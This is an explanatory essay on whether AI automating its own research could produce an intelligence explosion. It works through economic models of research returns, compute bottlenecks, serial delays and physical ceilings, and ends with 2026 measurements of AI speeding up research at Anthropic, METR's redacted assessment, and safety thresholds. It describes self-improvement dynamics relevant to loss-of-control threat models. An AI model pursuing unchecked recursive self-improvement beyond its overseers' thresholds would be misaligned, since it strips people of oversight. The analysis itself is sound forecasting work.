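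For example, suppose λ is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, and they do 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much work. If β is 0.5 (so r is 1.2 and p is 1.1), harder ideas reduce the percentage gain from a given amount of work to 71% of what it was. Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.07, so efficiency grows 7% faster after each doubling. If β is 0.8 (so r is 0.75 and p is 0.8), harder ideas reduce the gain to 57% of what it was, and growth becomes 13% slower after each doubling.

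If efficiency starts at 1 and the constant k is 1 per year, the two cases develop as follows:

| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 8 | 9.8 million | 119 |
| 10 | Infinite | 243 |

In the second case, efficiency after t years is (1 + t/5)^5, so it grows like the fifth power of time. That is still fast, but after ten years the percentage growth rate is a third of what it was at the start.

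The returns ratio shows whether the loop speeds up, but not by how much. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but p is only 1.05, so the model reaches infinity in 20 years instead of 10.

### Estimates from other fields

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and calculated that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, research productivity in the American economy as a whole had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Their figures imply that r is about 0.3, so research effort must double roughly three times to double the economy's productivity, a return too low to sustain the loop.

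Their figures for computer chips imply a much higher r, about 5. The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Thorstad cites that eighteenfold rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, but r was below 1 only for the economy as a whole.

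Software should be a closer comparison. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r for software fields including computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and two kinds of problem-solving program used in logic and planning. Doubling the research effort generally more than doubled efficiency, so r was above 1. In a follow-up on how large an explosion might be, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4, at which the loop quickly loses strength, to 3.6, at which it runs away.

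These figures may mislead for two reasons. Each field is much narrower than building a general AI system, where easy ideas may run out at a different rate. Researchers' computers also became much faster during the periods studied. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, an estimate of r that counts only people will be too high.

### Estimates from AI companies

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, deal with the second problem by counting computing power as part of research effort. They add up the growth in the human workforce, computing for experiments, and computing for AI that helps with research, weighting each by its share of spending. They assume that research effort, measured this way, has roughly tripled each year. On the estimate they use, the software efficiency of language models has also tripled each year,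 so r is about 1. If that is right, fully automated research would be on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

But AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling its efficiency doesn't double research effort. To measure how much it adds, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

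Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that increase came over those 16 points, productivity rose 9% per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point has been growing.

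The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is improving. The published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for the most advanced models run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, their formula gives:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
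| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the engineers' 9% is above the threshold, so the loop can already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

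Two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calculation as "very loose" in a research note for METR. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That seems a fair reading of their numbers, because the central estimate is below the threshold but ordinary uncertainty about a single input can move it above.

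### Several loops at once

Software is only one way for AI to improve itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues extended Jones's model to a network of technologies, in which progress in one technology can speed up research in another and AI can raise income that pays for more research. Whether growth accelerates depends on the combined strength of all the loops, measured by the largest eigenvalue of a table that lists how strongly each input boosts the others. Growth can accelerate even if no single loop would cause this alone.

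Cunningham and colleagues derive a version for AI in which the strengths of the loops add up. If AI did all the research and r were 0.75, the software loop would fall 0.25 short of the strength needed for progress to accelerate. But better AI also brings in money, which can buy more chips and data to improve the next AI. If this second loop had a strength of more than 0.25, progress would accelerate. The acceleration would be slower than in a pure software loop, because companies would have to sell the product and buy the equipment.

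Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is closely related to r. It has to exceed 1 for small improvements to grow from one development cycle to the next. He measures capability by the logarithm of the falling cost of research tasks, which is in effect the logarithm of software efficiency. When AI does the research in Jones's model, an improvement measured this way boosts later research at the rate λ, and research gets harder at the rate β. If every improvement passes fully into later research, the reproduction number is λ/β, the same as r.

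Some of the boost is lost in practice, for example when an AI system proposes a training method that fails its tests or that nobody has time to review. Burtsev multiplies the boost by the share that survives, which he calls "operational closure". If a quarter is lost, an r of 1.2 becomes a reproduction number of 0.9. He distinguishes closure from autonomy. A system that involves many people can have high closure if they evaluate AI's contributions efficiently, and a fully automatic one can have low closure if most of its output is unusable.

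The reproduction number can also change as research advances. In one of Burtsev's examples, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), where x is the level reached. If the boost from each improvement stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.6, after which the loop weakens. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, so the self-amplifying phase would end between the two here. These values are illustrative, and a new approach to building AI could move the limit further away.

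He also considers research that spreads between companies. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1. A study of either laboratory alone would miss this. Most estimates of r for a whole field already include such exchanges, but Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure comes from the engineers of one company.

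### The case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he uses their model but concludes that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no sign yet of runaway acceleration, and argues that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

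Naam finds the loop five to ten times too weak, whereas the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported leaves it short by a factor of less than two. Reliance on self-reported productivity could explain much of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold implies that Naam's shortfall corresponds to a rise in research effort of only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, so anyone who trusts that survey more than Anthropic's will end up fairly close to Naam.

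His point about exponentially rising resources is weaker because it depends on the choice of axes. Scores on the Epoch index rise by about the same number of points with each doubling of computing power. This looks like diminishing returns if every point is worth the same amount. But if the index is more like a chess rating, the same curve shows steady returns, or even increasing ones if each point adds more to research than the last.

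The threshold calculation avoids this problem because it uses two figures that depend on the index. The first is the number of points gained from a doubling of efficiency, and the second is the research effort gained from each point. If Epoch renumbered its index so that every point was half as large, the first figure would double, the second would halve, and the strength of the loop would stay the same. A curve of scores against resources provides only the first figure, so it can't show whether the loop sustains itself, however well it fits. Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is a better argument because it accounts for both gains.

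CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, published an argument with the same weakness. The argument is that designing intelligent machines may show the same diminishing returns as chess ratings. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of capability, growth is barely faster than linear. That conclusion follows only if progress in design depends on something like the rating rather than something like the odds of winning.

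Other sceptics focus on duplicated effort. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects self-improvement to be "lossy" instead of recursive, and argues that the more agents a company puts to work on a problem, the more loss and repetition it will see. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), also doubts that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase AI's abilities. In Jones's model, a million equal researchers make about 4,000 times as much progress as one if λ is 0.6, but only about 63 times as much if λ is 0.3.

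Estimates of r from past research already allow for duplication among people, so this objection lowers them only if AI agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. They might, because copies of one model have the same training and may all think of the same ideas. But they can also share results much faster than human teams can. The historical data can't show which effect is larger, because they come from research done almost entirely by people.

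Lambert also expects research to keep getting harder. He cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. This is a claim that β is above 0, which almost everyone in the debate accepts, but β has to be greater than λ to rule out a runaway loop.

### Direct tests of the loop

Experiments on small research systems could show whether improvements help with later ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an "ignition test" of this kind. The researchers first let an AI agent spend 50 steps improving a research agent. They then compared how well the improved agent and the original drove further improvement. Both worked on the same starting program, with three runs of 50 steps each.

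Final performance varied too much between runs for the researchers to call either agent better, although the improved agent was not obviously worse at the job. If a larger test found no difference, that would be evidence that gains in research ability were not feeding back, but three runs with each agent are too few to support that conclusion.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) examines coding agents that improve the software around a model while the model's weights stay frozen. An agent's gains must diminish if the set of changes it can reach is fixed and there is a limit to how good the result can be. It can avoid this only if the set keeps expanding by enough.

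Tools are one way to expand it. For instance, some software tests pass or fail at random, which hides whether a change has worked. If the agent writes a script that fixes this, then in every later round it can check changes that it couldn't check before. In Jones's equation, good tools can partly offset the loss of easy ideas and so keep β low. A system's improvement therefore won't necessarily run out just because its weights are frozen.

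### A large burst without a runaway loop

Even if r is below 1, automating research could cause a very large burst of progress. Suppose that software efficiency triples each year with human researchers, and that AI then enlarges the research workforce a hundredfold. With λ at 0.6, research becomes about 16 times as fast. With β at 0.8, r is 0.75, so growth starts to slow immediately. But efficiency would still rise about 1,800-fold in the first year, which would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace.

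Growth would slow to its old pace, a tripling each year, after a little over four years, when efficiency had risen a million-fold. At the old pace, efficiency would have risen about a hundredfold in that time. Software might reach a ceiling before then. Still, most of the change in this example comes from the sudden increase in the workforce, which happens whether r is above or below 1.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects a burst on roughly this scale. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. An r above 1 would make this more likely but isn't necessary. The forecast does depend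 on a hundredfold increase in researchers being useful without a similar increase in computing power for their experiments.

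## Bottlenecks and ceilings

A company that doubles its number of AI researchers doesn't double its research effort if they all have to wait for the same chips. Research takes experiments, equipment and time as well as thought, and a shortage of any of these can stall a loop whose returns look good in theory. Even if nothing stalls the loop, AI will eventually approach some upper limit.

### More researchers on the same chips

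AI researchers find out which ideas work mainly by testing them, which uses computing power. Extra researchers can get more out of a fixed stock of chips by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far labour can replace computing power. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company will raise its computing power per researcher if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Labour can largely replace computing power if σ is above 1, but the company needs plenty of both if it is below 1.

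The usual formula, with equal weight on labour and computing, is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour. If σ is exactly 1, research effort is √(K × L). Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the labour while computing power stays the same. Research effort changes as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
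|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). More labour shrinks 1/L towards zero, but 1/K stays at 1, so research effort can never exceed 2. A similar cap applies whenever σ is below 1. The loop then stalls, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort levels off.

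In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ at leading AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training. They looked at how much computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

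The estimate of σ depends on what counts as the second input. With raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so a 10% rise in relative wages would lead a company to use about 28% more computing per employee. With the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

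In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. One version counts raw computing, which became much cheaper relative to labour. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose, as would happen if computing were an easy substitute for people. The other version counts nearly full-sized experiments, which became more expensive because models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies that spend a rising share on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

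The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculate computing prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the result as similar.

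Limited computing power can also stop the loop without setting a hard cap on it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where σ is 1 and estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Doubling only the labour would then raise research effort by just 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Labour's one-third share also divides the returns ratio r by three, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. They call for direct experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

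*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, responds to the bottleneck argument. Estimates of σ from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson points out that these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

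He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up AI software even tenfold, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. He adds that the exact value within that range makes little difference early on. This is only roughly true, because with a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if it is 0.83.

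Davidson's best argument is that software progress does not seem to depend on near-full-sized experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If software progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. He still gave only a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, software improvements could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training.

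Computing power could also matter because much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that work better in larger training runs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The same ideas would have helped less if training runs had stayed the same size. Estimates of r from a period when training runs were growing would then be too high for a loop with a fixed number of chips. Davidson's organisation accepts this in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If software would improve half as fast with training computing held constant, r would be half as large, which could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Most central estimates of r are between 0.8 and 2, so halving them would leave few above 1.

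### Steps that take their own time

Money can buy more chips, but it can't make a five-year medical study finish in a week. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 90 days of thinking, programming and analysis and a 10-day training run. If AI makes the 90 days of work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so research goes only ten times faster. Speeding up that work tenfold already cuts the project to 19 days, and a hundredfold speedup cuts it to just under 11. After that, even a far more intelligent system saves almost no time unless it can shorten the training run.

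Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks rests on this arithmetic. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to the last 5% of a mostly automated process, which might consist of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. People can sometimes get around such steps. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies bypassed Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but this changed the industry only after years of trials and negotiation with regulators.

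A slow step limits progress less if it can be run many times in parallel. If every new drug needs five years of clinical trials, a laboratory that finds ten times as many promising drugs can start ten times as many trials, provided that it can recruit the patients. The rate of new drugs stays the same for five years and then rises tenfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats fixed lags of a few years as delaying, but not preventing, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

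The delay is more serious when each round has to wait for the previous one. The largest training runs occupy a great many chips for weeks or months, and the next model usually builds on what the company learned from them. Chip factories take years to build. Steps like these limit how short the generation time can get.

Work that only people can do might also hold the loop back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can perform. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and also becomes efficient enough to supply more labour for the tasks it already does. Doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing on the other. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread across more work.

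The model is less strict than the 100-day example, because extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage in another. If AI did 90% of the tasks with unlimited labour, and extra work on those tasks could not make up for a shortage in the rest, human researchers would concentrate on the other 10% and research effort would rise tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61 between tasks, it could rise about 370-fold.

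Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's test to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. The need for human work therefore seems to limit acceleration less than efficiency does. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, AI research accelerated indefinitely 49% of the time. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of the simulations, only the automation of new tasks in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

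Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so it probably makes an explosion look too easy. The estimate for human tasks also depends on a long extrapolation, because METR's longest tasks take a skilled person about 16 hours and a research programme can last for years. Such a programme may also need abilities that short tasks don't test.

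### The complexity brake

Paul Allen's "complexity brake" comes from a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* essay he wrote with Mark Greaves in reply to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. The forecasting project AI Impacts sets out the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and getting that software requires understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

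Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, saw no sign of such a speed-up. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance takes more work than the last. Breakthroughs come irregularly and don't follow the smooth curve of Moore's law. Allen and Greaves concluded that nobody could write the software that would set off a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

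Cannon (2011) replied the same month, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Scanning has played little part in AI since then, but his general point has held up well. Engineers built language models without a detailed theory of human thought, and they still can't fully explain how the models produce their answers.

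This refutes the claim that understanding must come first, but the brake may still apply, since trial and error can also become harder as a field advances. Part of the difficulty may be specific to people, though. Scientists spend years learning a speciality, and as the body of theory grows, they must train for longer or specialise more narrowly. One AI system can already draw on the literature of many specialities at once.

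### From AI research to the whole economy

AI research is a small part of the economy, and making it a thousand times faster would not by itself build houses or care for the old. Suppose that machines performed a fifth of all the tasks in the economy at no cost, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5. Even if people moved to the other four-fifths, total output would rise by at most 56% (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56). Spread over ten years, that would add about 4.6 percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth would end. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on activities that improve slowly.

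Other models produce very different results. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough to make economic growth explosive. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. In their model, growth explodes if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, counting the gains from faster research. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has had unusually high returns.

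The 13% figure depends on setting σ between tasks at 1, which excludes the Baumol effect. In the earlier example, machines do a fifth of all tasks, well over 13%, and output still rises by at most 56%. That example leaves out research, but research would run into a similar cap. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which adding more AI workers becomes less valuable as their number grows, so growth trails off. Automating new tasks fast enough could offset this.

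Even in an explosive model, output may take many decades to head towards infinity if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold. In one rough calculation by Davidson and colleagues, which again ignores bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The result is better evidence of how much ignoring bottlenecks matters than of what will happen in the next six years.

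*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar assumption about science in general, though it allows for the cost of equipment. It gives mental labour 70% of the weight in research, based on its share of American research spending. A hundredfold increase in that labour then raises research effort 25-fold (100^0.7) with the same laboratories. New technology from this research would drive an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth.

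Businesses would still have to put the inventions to use. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a company whose AI agents set out to cure Alzheimer's disease. They hire other agents to build a data centre, mine the metals for it and build a reactor to power the mines. An economy like this could grow very quickly without waiting for human customers. But it would still need permits and grid connections, and someone would have to test the cure on patients. According to the essay, growth will probably be very high eventually, but the economy as a whole is unlikely to see super-exponential growth this decade.

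An intelligence explosion inside AI companies is therefore compatible with only a modest change in economic statistics for several years. This gap could not last forever, because the companies need customers or investors to pay for more and more chips.

### How high the ceiling might be

Training data may limit AI progress, since human examples can't show an AI how to do better than the best people. Forethought accepts in its 2026 article on data that this will slow progress. Above the human level, an AI would have to produce its own examples by thinking longer about a problem, or practise on problems whose answers it can check. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials and programs that taught AI about the present ones.

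Forethought argues that such handicaps lengthen every step, but that each step can still be shorter than the one before. If the steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. The argument is sound if the handicap stays the same. If the handicap instead grew at every step, multiplying the original times by 1.5, 2.25 and then about 3.4, the steps would take about 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has been able to test whether it would stay constant far above the human level.

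Each kind of algorithm or chip has its own ceiling. Ord notes that the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than another kind of program running on the same computers, and that the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. An explosion that couldn't switch to a new approach would stop at the limit of the old one, so two explosions that started with different approaches could end at very different levels.

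Energy quickly becomes a limit if efficiency stops improving. Suppose an AI company runs its AI researchers on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each doubling of the AI workforce would need twice the electricity. If the workforce doubled every three months, it would double twelve times in three years, and the company would need more than 4,000 gigawatts, which is more than all the world's power stations generate on average today.

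Physics allows much more than that. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so machines that matched its efficiency could run 50 million minds on the same gigawatt. Signals in the brain travel at most about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light. Expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. Ord points out that the Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a mind that needed the resources of many stars would take a very long time to build.

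Intelligence also has limits that no amount of hardware removes. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn facts about the world. It could lose a game that started from a hopeless position, and it might not be able to predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead. Even an intelligence explosion that went as far as possible would not necessarily produce an all-knowing system, though discussions of superintelligence sometimes assume it would.

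None of these ceilings has to be close to the human level, and a distant ceiling has little effect on early growth. Suppose an AI system starts out doing as much research as the human workforce and can eventually do at most a thousand times as much. If its output follows a logistic S-curve, its percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/1,000, where A is its research output as a multiple of the human workforce's. The growth rate is still 99% of what it would be without the ceiling when A is 10, and 90% when A is 100.

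If output doubled every three months without a ceiling, it would reach 500 times the human level in about two years and three months. With the ceiling, it would take about two and a half years. People living through this would hardly notice the ceiling until most of the change was over. If the system could never do more than twice the research that people do now, it would already be halfway to its ceiling on the first day.

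## What measurements of AI research show

In 2026, outsiders began to get detailed figures on how much AI speeds up AI research, most of them from one company, Anthropic. Such figures might be evidence that AI is making research faster, that the speed-up is growing, or that the growth is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Only self-sustaining growth would amount to an intelligence explosion.

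### Counting the work that AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure was under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much AI had contributed.

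AI's share of research work also differs from its share of the progress. If AI now does 26% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the less important work.

The share has risen steeply since February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does almost all of it by the end of that year. But the share can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

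Figures for the share of code written by AI are more dramatic but less informative, because they leave out the work of deciding what the code should do and checking that it does it. Anthropic stated in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). The company's October filing to go public gave a share of over 90% for September.

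The amount of code written is also a poor guide to how much research gets done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive, so eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. When code takes less effort to write, people also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Some AI-written code is also not good enough to use. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in one standard benchmark.

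Surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them have different problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no".

People are also poor judges of their own speed. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan doubted an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain, and pointed to a 2025 experiment by METR. In it, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much time the tools save them.

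### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

How fast the models improve is a more direct measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates this speed from the company's internal data. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks there, until October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI.

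METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR calls it highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 18 to 34 months at the old pace.

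The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other companies may also have sped up less.

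METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If that guess is right, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9.

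Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw the data, and they did not all agree.

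METR's independence also has limits. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

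METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

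The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

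### A single jump or a faster trend

Anthropic's scores could have risen unusually far in a year because one exceptionally good model raised them once and progress then continued at the old pace, or because the pace itself increased. A single jump would be weak evidence of a feedback loop.

The scores of unreleased models continue to climb steeply after Mythos, a family of Anthropic models, which rules out a single jump. The scores of released models alone could reasonably be read as showing one because, as Mowshowitz explains, they step up with Mythos and the trend otherwise looks much as it did before.

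A mixture of the two is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. This version fit the scores quite well. METR's own recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If dprkay's version is right, part of last year's gain won't recur, and the trend from now on will be nearer 25 points a year. The chart has too few models for anyone to choose between the two with confidence.

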